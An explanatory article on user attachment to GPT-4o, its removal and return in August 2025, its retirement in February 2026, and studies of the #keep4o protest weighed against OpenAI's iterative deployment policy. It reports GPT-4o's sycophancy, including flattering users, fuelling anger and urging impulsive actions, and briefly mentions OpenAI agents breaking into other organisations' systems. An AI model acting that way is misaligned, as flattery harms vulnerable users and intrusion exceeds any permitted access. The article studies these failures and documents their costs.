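# User attachment to GPT-4o and whether iterative deployment caught it in time

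## GPT-4o and the policy of learning from release

GPT-4o is an AI model that the American company OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. For more than a year it was the standard model behind OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and some people who talked with it every day grew attached to it. When OpenAI removed it in August 2025, they protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI did not permanently remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. By then, researchers, OpenAI's own figures and several lawsuits had raised the question of whether some of these bonds were harmful.

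OpenAI releases AI systems in successive versions, watches what happens when people use them, and tries to correct problems that nobody foresaw before it releases more capable versions. The company calls this policy iterative deployment. Attachment to GPT-4o is a hard test of the policy because it forms over weeks or months of ordinary use, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. People who have studied the case disagree about whether OpenAI found the problem in time or only after it had spread.

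### One name, several models

GPT-4o ("o" for "omni") is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and writes by predicting what comes next. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it accepts text, audio, images and video and can answer in text, audio or images. It replies to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly the pace of human conversation. On English text and code it only matches OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 Turbo, so its main advances are its speed and its handling of sound and pictures.

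GPT-4o also reached far more people than GPT-4, which OpenAI had at first limited to subscribers. At the launch, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced that GPT-4o would be free for everyone, with up to five times the usage limit for paying users, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Rolls Out Next Evolution of ChatGPT* (2024) reported.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used OpenAI's release records to calculate how long GPT-4o was in service. Wu is an independent researcher who studied Keep4o, the user movement (named after its hashtag) that campaigned to keep the model available. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, the one that answers when the user has not chosen another, for 451 days, until 7 August 2025. No other default has lasted as long, excluding the original ChatGPT model. GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 641 days after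 its release. Business, enterprise and education customers still had it inside Custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers, who reach the models through an interface called the API, had a separate timetable.

GPT-4o changed considerably while keeping the same name. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after a faulty update that April, OpenAI counted five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Someone who used GPT-4o from June 2024 to June 2025 had in effect talked with several models. OpenAI also kept dated, frozen copies for developers, but Wu notes that the latest is from November 2024 and that the company never issued one for the later version that ChatGPT users knew. Any claim about how GPT-4o behaved therefore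 needs a date, and an experiment on a frozen copy may not describe the model that people asked to have back.

### How OpenAI trained and checked it

OpenAI first trained GPT‑4o on web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio and video, with a cut-off in October 2023, according to its safety report on the model, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). After this base training, a model can continue a text but has no consistent way of responding to people.

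The model's manner comes from post-training, which OpenAI described in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers written by people or earlier models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI uses many scores, called reward signals, which separately measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

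These signals can conflict. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and one possible reply points out that the plan has no customers while another calls it bold. A signal for correctness favours the criticism, but a signal based on what users like may well favour the praise, since OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback sometimes rewards agreeableness. Over a very large number of such comparisons, the relative weight of the signals determines which kind of reply the finished model tends to give. For every major update to GPT-4o, OpenAI ran a new round of post-training, in which it tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one candidate for release.

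The candidate then went through a review. As of May 2025 it had four parts:

- Offline evaluations run the model on prepared sets of questions and conversations, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, without any live users.
- Expert testing means that experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge whether it feels right; inside the company these are "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations check mainly whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model, and also how it answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
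- Small A/B tests give the new version to a limited number of users and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one.

For a big launch, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw out bad behaviour. For GPT-4o, it used more than 100 outside testers, who spoke a total of 45 languages. They worked in four phases from early March to late June 2024, with a particular focus on risks from speech. OpenAI also graded the model under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules on severe dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework allowed release only at a grade of "medium" or below, and GPT-4o scored low in three categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion.

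Most of this process was designed to detect malicious users or catastrophic risks, so it was poorly suited to noticing a lonely person who talked with the model until two in the morning. The A/B test was the one routine stage that put a new version in front of ordinary users, and it measured what they liked and how much they used the model. Someone who was starting to rely on the model too heavily could look like a satisfied customer on both measures.

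### What OpenAI means by iterative deployment

OpenAI set out the policy before GPT-4o existed, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which TechTalks' *OpenAI’s AGI strategy* discussed in February 2023. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI feared that a world unprepared for such a system would have only "one shot to get it right". It planned to release weaker systems first, learn from them in "a tight feedback loop", and let people and institutions work out what they want while the stakes were still fairly low. It said it would change course significantly if the dangers of deployment outweighed the benefits.

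Two months later, OpenAI gave a more practical reason. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", however much the company tests, because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a system. It describes releasing new systems cautiously, with substantial safeguards, to "a steadily broadening group of people".

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, contains the fullest version of the argument, which depends on how one expects AI to progress. If AGI arrives as a sudden jump, developers can learn little about it directly from today's systems, so they should practise by treating those systems with more caution than they seem to need. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the next, so developers can make the next one safer by learning from the current one in real use. OpenAI says it moved from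 the first view to the second, and it concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Where a model's risks become unacceptable, the company says it might instead test only in controlled settings or restrict access to trusted users. It also concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, although the case for learning from release depends on those lessons carrying over.

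Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to this account. OpenAI had cited GPT-2, a 2019 model it initially withheld, as its example of having been too cautious. Brundage replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He worried more that the new text tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported.

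The dispute over GPT-2 matters here because "iterative deployment" can refer to two different practices. A company can widen access in stages and stop if something looks wrong, or it can release to everyone and fix problems as they appear. GPT-4o was closer to the second. Its features arrived gradually, with advanced voice mode going first to a limited group, and new versions followed every few months, but the model itself was available to free users from the start. This departed from the "steadily broadening group" described in 2023, and it meant that a problem in the default model could reach a very large audience before anyone had learned from a small one.

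OpenAI's later statements keep the policy alongside other safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was misplaced but led the company to discover iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) stressed that society has to contend with each level of capability in turn, which takes time. He said iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy, and he made a promise against which the GPT-4o case can be measured: "We will not get everything right, but we will learn quickly and course-correct."

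He was still defending the approach in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the computer systems of other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he called iterative deployment the only known way to make the technology safe, since some risks emerge only once a product is out in the world. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled that the company had once debated developing its systems in isolation until they were finished. Brockman found that option more frightening, because somebody would then have to switch on a powerful system that had never been exposed to the real world.

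OpenAI's newest wording would require more proof in advance. Its essay of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the test for the first threshold would centre on whether people can still monitor the models. This would guard against systems slipping out of human control, but it would not obviously have caught a moderately capable chatbot that people became too fond of.

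OpenAI's statements from 2023 to early 2025 have a similar gap. They cover misuse at length, and the 2025 text sorts the failures of AI into misuse, misaligned systems and disruption of society. A harmful bond with a chatbot could fit the second category, which includes systems that influence people to do what they otherwise would not, but none of the company's examples is about companionship. In its post of May 2025, OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. The company did learn something new from release, but it took about a year of mass use.

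### Attachment, emotional reliance and sycophancy

Discussions of GPT-4o often run these terms together, and a good deal of the disagreement about the case comes from that.

Attachment is a user's felt bond with a particular model. For example, a woman who writes fiction with GPT-4o most evenings may know its turns of phrase and be annoyed when another model answers. This bond may do her no harm, and perhaps some good. Wu cites interviews that Skjuve and colleagues held in 2021 with 18 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who could find the relationship rewarding and good for their well-being. The group is small and the evidence is self-reported, but it is enough to show that attachment is not harmful by definition.

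OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" for attachment that shows signs of coming at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The same woman would fall into this category if she stopped returning her friends' calls and began missing work to keep talking with the model. Emotional reliance is a matter of degree, so any count of the people affected will depend on where the counter draws the line. OpenAI has written of "unhealthy levels" of emotional reliance, which suggests that the company regards some lower level as acceptable.

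Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user when it should not. For example, a man furious with his sister drafts a message cutting her off, and the chatbot praises his courage and urges him to send it tonight. OpenAI uses the word for more than compliments. Its account of the faulty April 2025 update lists validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

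A tester can find sycophancy in a transcript, sometimes in a single reply, but attachment is harder to detect because it is a state of the user and takes time to form. Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 users of companion chatbots for twelve weeks and found that the relationships generally developed gradually and differed a lot between users. Emotional reliance is even harder to see, because much of the evidence for it is in the user's life offline.

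So attachment and flattery can each occur without the other. A novelist may be devoted to a model that tells her bluntly which chapters drag, because it is patient with her and she is used to its style. When OpenAI (2026) explained why it had once brought GPT-4o back, it mentioned paying users who needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model, which sounds more like a writer's habit than a desire for praise. Flattery can also fail to win users' affection. A programmer who wants a bug fixed may ignore three lines of compliments or find them annoying, and OpenAI conceded that the flattery of the April 2025 update could be "uncomfortable or unsettling".

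They can also reinforce each other. The Replika users in the 2021 interviews valued a chatbot that seemed accepting, understanding and non-judgmental. Accepting a person is different from agreeing with everything the person believes, but a user may give both a thumbs-up, and a reward signal built on such ratings does not separate the two.

The difference matters most when a company tries to fix the problem. A developer can reduce sycophancy by changing the model without removing anything most users would miss, but the change itself may harm someone attached to the model. Wu cites Banks's 2024 study of the closure of Soulmate AI, another companion service, in which some users described the loss as a technical deletion and others as a death.

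## The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, its return and its final retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew at least eight older models from ChatGPT without notice, including GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes that day's release notes and describes a gradual rollout. Each account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5. If a user reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o, GPT-5 answered. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

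OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify ChatGPT, whose menu of models had become confusing, with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Many people stayed on the default and missed a year of improvements. GPT-5 would automatically choose the right model for each question. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation.

There were some signs that the removal might go badly. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison relays a comment on the post by Casey Fiesler, a professor who discussed it on TikTok. Fiesler said that a chatbot should be more careful with people who rely on it for life advice, but that taking it away from them without warning could hurt them too. On 2 August, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse to hold a funeral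 for Claude 3, a discontinued family of models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, the mourners were easy to dismiss as local eccentrics until ChatGPT's users reacted in much the same way less than two weeks later.

Complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost immediately. Some users missed a tool they had worked with, while others wrote as if they had lost someone. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. A commenter quoted by Willison had relied on the model for creative collaboration, "emotional nuance" and roleplay, and found that GPT-5 disrupted all of it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites press reports that a student told Altman the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

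### The reversal, 8 to 12 August

Accounts of the reversal give different dates because Altman announced it more than once. On Friday, 8 August, about a day after GPT-5 launched, he wrote on Reddit a few minutes before noon Pacific time that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, one of its paid plans. He said the company would watch usage to decide how long to support the model. On Sunday, 10 August, the date Platformer gives, he said again that GPT-4o would return. He also raised the limits on GPT-5's slower "reasoning" mode and said ChatGPT would start showing which model had answered.

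On 12 August, Altman announced on X that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users, fulfilling the 8 August promise to restore it. He also said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model again.

OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o to the free plan, so free users lost it for good on 7 August. Those who had grown attached to it had to subscribe or do without. OpenAI's later reports on the model's use therefore leave out free users who still wanted it but did not subscribe.

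Altman seemed a bit surprised by the reaction, according to Platformer. He wrote on X that people's attachment to particular models feels "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on in their workflows. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, also conceded that dropping GPT-4o had been "a miss".

Altman's sentence combines practical and emotional dependence on the model, and OpenAI responded to both by restoring access. Bringing the old model back for a while is a reasonable remedy for people whose workflows broke, since they need time to adapt, but more time with it may or may not help people who have come to rely on it emotionally.

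### The retirement of February 2026

OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice of the second removal. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini, and it did so on that date. Whether two weeks amounts to "plenty of notice" is debatable. Platformer had argued in August 2025 that people deserve at least several months to move from one model to another. OpenAI gave longer notice when it retired two other models in May 2026, with thirty days for users of GPT-4.5 and ninety for users of o3.

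OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* says that feedback from users who missed GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot sounds. OpenAI judged that it could retire GPT-4o because of these improvements and because most usage was already on GPT-5.2. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* reported that the company accepted the loss would frustrate some users.

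Many of the people who had campaigned in August did not accept GPT-5.2 as a replacement. Some of their objections had little to do with friendship. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user who called the model "a vital accessibility aid" and cites another who described it as vital support for people with chronic illness, disabilities or neurodivergence. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Altman appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not address the retirement directly, but he said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and "no longer an abstract concept". The article also reports that some users tried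 to build their own copies of the model through the API.

Those copies were likely to have only limited success. On 17 February, Wu notes, OpenAI also removed the API version that had tracked the model inside ChatGPT. Developers were left with older frozen versions, which lacked many of the changes the people asking for GPT-4o had grown used to.

### What the 0.1% figure counts

To support the retirement, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. News outlets have reworded this in ways that slightly change its meaning. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that 0.1% of users picked the model "on any given day", while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports 0.1% "of daily users". All of these are daily figures, so they don't show how many people used GPT-4o over a week or a month.

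The number of people in the 0.1% depends on which user total OpenAI used. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated about 100,000 people from an estimate of 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and if OpenAI used a total of that size, 0.1% would be 700,000 people. The smaller number is probably closer, because it is more natural to compare the people who chose GPT-4o on a given day with everyone who used ChatGPT that day.

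A daily count also misses people who used the model less often. Suppose that *D* people choose GPT-4o on an average day, and that each of them does so on *d* days a week on average. The number of different people who choose it over the week is then

*W* = 7*D* / *d*.

If the model has 100,000 daily users and they all use it every day, it also has 100,000 weekly users. If the average person uses it two days a week, it has 350,000 weekly users. Converting OpenAI's daily figure into a weekly one therefore requires knowing how many days a week the average person uses the model.

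By January 2026 only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, but OpenAI's figure of 0.1% refers to "users" in general. The share of eligible people who chose it was therefore 0.1% divided by the fraction of users who had access. For example, if one user in twenty was a subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers, and if one in ten was, it would be 1%. Both are still small minorities, but they are twenty and ten times the figure OpenAI gave.

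Many people had used GPT-4o because it was the default. From August 2025 the default was GPT-5, and even subscribers who wanted GPT-4o had to pick it from the menu. The drop to 0.1% therefore doesn't show which model people preferred, because it partly resulted from OpenAI's decisions about price and defaults.

The 0.1% figure may still be quite accurate as an estimate of how many people would notice the retirement on a given day, but it is a poor measure of attachment. It includes subscribers who picked GPT-4o because they liked its prose and leaves out free users who had talked with it every night until August.

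### Four attempts to study the protest

Researchers have tried to learn what upset the protesters by reading their posts. Lai, of Syracuse University, used X's official search service to collect every English post with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, including replies. Two people read every post and marked the themes. Wu collected posts with the same hashtag in 38 languages over eight months, excluding replies, and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared Japanese and English posts from the two days after the launch. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, measured how the mood on Reddit changed around the releases of several companies' models, including GPT-5.

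| Study | Posts | Period | How the author found them | Posts expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482, from 381 accounts on X | 6–14 August 2025 | #keep4o, English only | about 27% of all posts |
| Naito | 150, over 90% from X | 8–9 August 2025 | search words such as "4o" | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English |
| Wu | 61,846, from 6,270 accounts on X | August 2025 to March 2026 | #keep4o, 38 languages | 36.7% of posts that stated a reason |
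| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | 668,063 on Reddit | October 2022 to December 2025 | 20 forums about chatbots | no overall share |

The percentages in the last column aren't comparable. Wu's 36.7% is a share of the 22,879 posts that gave any reason, of which 8,403 cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship as a reason to keep the model. Those 8,403 posts are just under 15% of the 57,419 that were clear enough to interpret. Wu also required posts to make an argument, so one that only said how much its author missed GPT-4o might count as attachment for Lai but not for Wu.

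Naito's figures depend heavily on how he classified posts. He found attachment in 38% of his English posts, compared with 27% of Lai's, even though his search words were broader than the campaign's hashtag and would be expected to produce a lower share. His rule of putting doubtful cases in whichever category had the stronger emotional tone may partly explain this.

The same rule affects his main result, the gap between the languages. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 58 expressed attachment, compared with 29 of the 76 English ones, so the odds were nearly six times higher in Japanese. With so few posts, the estimate is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 12.1), but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But Naito says posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese, and his rule would make those more likely to be coded as attachment. English posts were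 more often memes and in-jokes that he couldn't classify. He was also the only human coder, and the second coder was GPT-5.

He explains the gap with a well-known psychological theory that people in East Asian cultures tend to see themselves through their relationships more than Westerners do. That could be right, but he did not measure how the posters saw themselves, and differences in who posts on X in each country, or in how people write there, could produce the same pattern. The comparison does show that an English-only sample, like Lai's, may misrepresent the worldwide reaction.

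### How much of it was about work

Lai found two kinds of investment in GPT-4o. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, 13% expressed what she calls instrumental dependency, meaning reliance on the model as a tool, and 6% expressed both. One creative professional described the sudden loss as a huge blow to business. Another user, who had named the companion Rui, felt that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

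The 13% is a less reliable measure of dependence for work than it looks. In Lai's appendix, only 55 posts (3.7%) are coded for productivity, while 143 in the same group are coded for feeling validated or understood by the model, which many readers would call relational. The 27% is too low a measure of relational attachment by Lai's own codebook, which lists treating the model as more than a tool under relationships. That code alone covers 489 posts, more than the 402 that make up the 27%, so her headline total must exclude it. Including it would raise the relational share to at least a third.

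The balance between feeling and usefulness shifts considerably depending on how the codes are grouped, and 59% of the posts carried none of the ten codes. The sample also included few people, and they posted unevenly. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one wrote 79. Lai did not exclude automated accounts.

Wu's larger collection gives some support to the view that motives were mixed. After the relationship itself, the most common reasons were the way GPT-4o talked and the quality of its answers (31% of posts that gave a reason), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent alternative (28%). Posts could have two reasons, and most did. Of the posts that praised the model's style, 42% also cited trust or a continuing relationship. It is hard to tell where liking the model's style becomes a bond with the model, and the people posting may not have known either.

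These numbers are provisional because they come from a single-author preprint by Wu, and the checks on its automated classification of posts are unfinished. Five AI models and one human agreed reasonably well on how to classify reasons in a test sample of 200 posts. Nobody has yet tested the other classifications this way, including those of what users demanded.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues found a similar mix of practical and emotional complaints on Reddit. They used an AI model to classify posts about a single chatbot as positive, negative or neutral, then compared equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5, the positive share fell by 3.5 percentage points and the negative share rose by 10.3, the worst reception of any OpenAI model they studied. Complaints about losing a familiar companion increased, as did complaints about broken writing and coding workflows, inconsistent behaviour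 and declining performance.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o on the same day, so comparing posts on Reddit's chatbot forums before and after can't separate disappointment with the new model from grief over the old one. Some people would have complained about GPT-5 even if GPT-4o had stayed available. These forums also attract keen, technically minded users, who may care more than most about which model they get.

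### Lost choice

Lai argues that users' private grievances became a campaign for rights because OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. She thinks attachment to a tool and dependence on it do not explain that change by themselves. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called it a basic right.

To test this, she searched the posts for two sets of phrases. One set described a loss of choice, ranging from mild mentions of disruption to words such as "forced" and "imposed". The other expressed protest in terms of rights, consent or a say in decisions. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also included this kind of protest, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The difference for grief and betrayal was smaller and could be due to chance.

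The strength of the wording also seems to matter, though the evidence is thin. Posts with moderate language about lost choice were no more likely to mention rights than posts with little or none. The share mentioning rights rose to 52% among posts with the most coercive language, but there were only 31 such posts, and Lai treats the result as suggestive.

There are two reasons for caution about the whole finding. The phrase lists missed most of the posts that human readers had judged to be about lost choice, so the comparison rests on the few that used the most obvious wording. The two things Lai compared are also close in meaning, since someone who writes that OpenAI forced GPT-5 on them is close to saying that they should have had a choice. Lai kept the two lists of phrases separate and says that her data show only an association, although in her abstract she makes a stronger claim, calling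 the loss of choice "a key catalyst".

Still, users' demands also suggest that the campaign was not made up only of people missing a companion, who would presumably have asked for its return and not much else. In Wu's collection, users asked for accountability from OpenAI in 46% of the posts with an explicit demand, and for access to GPT-4o in 42%. Some of the anger at OpenAI had later causes, such as its practice from September 2025 of switching sensitive conversations to another model.

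Only 2.3% of the interpretable posts in Wu's collection were mainly about alternatives and how to move to them. Lai suggests that users felt their companion's identity was tied to one particular model on OpenAI's servers, so they could not take it to a competitor and could only put pressure on the company. This is a plausible explanation for the campaigners, but a weaker one for users in general, because anyone who had quietly switched to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

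The committed campaigners also seem to have diverged from other users, most of whom had probably moved on by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. On Reddit, Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that mood partly recovered after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, mostly because complaints about GPT-5 died down. Among the #keep4o accounts on X, Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, above its previous high in August 2025.

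### Attachment without a measure of harm

In its routine checks, OpenAI had mistaken users' attachment to GPT-4o for ordinary customer satisfaction. It recognized the attachment within a day of removing the model. In that sense it did learn from deployment, but by accident and from a product decision it soon regretted.

Nobody can tell from the protest how common such bonds were. Attachment may not have been rare even though Wu's 6,270 accounts are a tiny fraction of 700 million weekly users, because most people never post about the software they use, and someone embarrassed about the relationship would have had even less reason to. The figures can't be scaled up either, because nobody knows how much more likely attached users were to join the campaign than indifferent ones. OpenAI's own estimates, drawn from ChatGPT conversations, are a better source on prevalence, whatever their faults.

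Harm is even harder to judge from a post. One user in Lai's sample wrote that GPT-4o brought comfort in moments of depression. Someone who was recovering and seeing friends again could have written that, but so could someone who had stopped seeing them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. She also thought that some users would grieve for the chatbot as they would for a friend. Grief shows that a bond was strong but not whether it was harmful, because people grieve for good relationships as well as bad ones.

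Lai's code for posts in which the model took the place of human company comes closest to what OpenAI means by emotional reliance. The published count is 27 posts, or 1.8%, but it includes only those on which her two readers agreed. One reader marked about 2% of the posts and the other nearly 8%.

There is also a more basic problem with looking for harm in these posts, because people campaigning to keep GPT-4o had good reason to describe how it had helped them and very little reason to mention how it had harmed them, particularly when critics were already calling them addicted or delusional. About 13% of the posts that made a demand in Wu's collection objected to that kind of label. Users who had come to regret the relationship, and relatives who had watched it develop, had no reason to post under a hashtag that asked for the model back.

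## Four views on whether deployment caught the problem in time

People who agree on what happened to GPT-4o still disagree about whether iterative deployment worked. OpenAI has never published its argument as a list, but its conclusion, that releasing today's models helps make later ones safe, depends on four premises:

1. A problem shows itself in use while its effects are still small.
2. The developer recognises it.
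3. The developer can correct it.
4. The correction arrives before the next generation of models.

All four views have some basis in OpenAI's own writing. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI hoped to learn quickly while the stakes were low. Two years later, it added that real use guides research on the next generation of safeguards, and that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize".

The premises of iterative deployment fit ordinary faults well. If a chatbot gives out wrong train times, a few people miss their trains and complain, and the developer fixes the fault before many more do. Attachment is harder to notice, judge and fix. People who enjoy the bond don't complain about it, the developer has to decide whether it is a fault at all, and removing the model may hurt the people its removal is meant to protect.

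The premises also imply two different deadlines. One is to correct a problem before it reaches many people, and the other is to correct it before the next models arrive. A company could miss the first deadline and meet the second by correcting a problem after it had harmed many people but before building anything more powerful. Some of the disagreement about GPT-4o comes from people having different deadlines in mind.

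### OpenAI: use showed what tests could not

OpenAI made its case for iterative deployment most directly in its 2 May 2025 post about the faulty April update. It said that real-world use helps it spot subtler problems, and that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice. If requests for personal advice had become much more common within a year, as the company believed, even a good test written for GPT-4o's launch would have reflected how people used chatbots at the time.

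Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a similar account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other company leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Kwon said the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

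OpenAI then acted on what it learned. It started withdrawing the April update three days after finishing the rollout, began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and in August made the less validating GPT-5 the default. In mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". On this account, all four premises held, and the next generation, GPT-5, corrected the problem.

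OpenAI admits that it made "the wrong call" when it launched the April model even though some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. It treats this as an error in applying iterative deployment, and has promised to let problems of personality and behaviour block future launches. Wu records blunter criticism of GPT-4o as a whole from a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon". He wrote in November 2025 that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. On that view, OpenAI finished correcting the problem when it retired GPT-4o.

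OpenAI's case is weakest in its premises about how small the effects would be and whether the company would recognize them. Altman said that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". A very small percentage of ChatGPT's users could still be a large number of people. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but by its own account their work was not yet part of how it decided whether to release a model.

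If OpenAI is right that learning from the use of today's assistants is one of the best ways to make more capable question-answering systems safe, it should keep releasing models and turn each failure it finds into a test that later models must pass.

### Former staff and plaintiffs: OpenAI had been warned

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, had watched people come to depend on Replika, a companion chatbot that once ran on OpenAI's technology.

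The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers intend to prove that the company rushed its chatbot to market for profit, according to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025).

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology chiefs of US government agencies, concludes from the public record alone that OpenAI released the April update prematurely. OpenAI went ahead even though its own rules prohibited sycophancy in its models and its testers had doubts about the update. The brief also cites a Financial Times report from earlier that month that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. A few days after that report, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the list of risks it assesses before a release.

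These critics mostly accept that OpenAI could have corrected the problem, but they deny that it needed hundreds of millions of users to discover it. Their argument also shows a gap in the four premises, which require the developer to be able to correct a problem but not to want to. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success inside the company by April 2025. That gave OpenAI a reason to hesitate over a problem whose main symptom was that some people returned too often.

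A warning also has to be convincing enough to stop a launch. If OpenAI required proof of immediate danger, as Brundage feared it would, Krueger's concerns could not have met that standard, because they were general and came years before GPT-4o.

The more specific the warnings were, the more they count against OpenAI. An engineer who knows that lonely people can become dependent on a companion app cannot predict from that alone which update to a general assistant will encourage dependence, or how strongly. Krueger may be right that OpenAI foresaw this kind of harm even if Kwon is right that the behaviour he saw in March 2025 was new.

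On this view, further experience with today's assistants is unlikely to help much unless someone outside OpenAI can make the company act on what it learns. Tangermann, in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*, reports Adler's argument that people deserve "more than just a company's word" that it has dealt with safety issues. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

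### Too late by OpenAI's own standard

Other critics focus on how far the problem had spread by the time OpenAI noticed it, more than on what the company knew. GPT-4o had been the default model for about ten months when the odd emails reached Altman in March 2025, and OpenAI said that spring that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI therefore had no good way to tell whether the effects were still small.

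The psychiatric trade press made this criticism early. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), published a week after GPT-5 came out, says OpenAI released ChatGPT prematurely in 2022 and did not anticipate that people would use it as a therapist. It attributes this partly to the lack of mental health professionals in chatbot development. An opinion article published in Psychiatric Times on 1 December 2025 calls the public "unwilling and unwitting guinea pigs". It says companies promised reform under pressure from the media and lawsuits, but that the reform may be "more performative than real".

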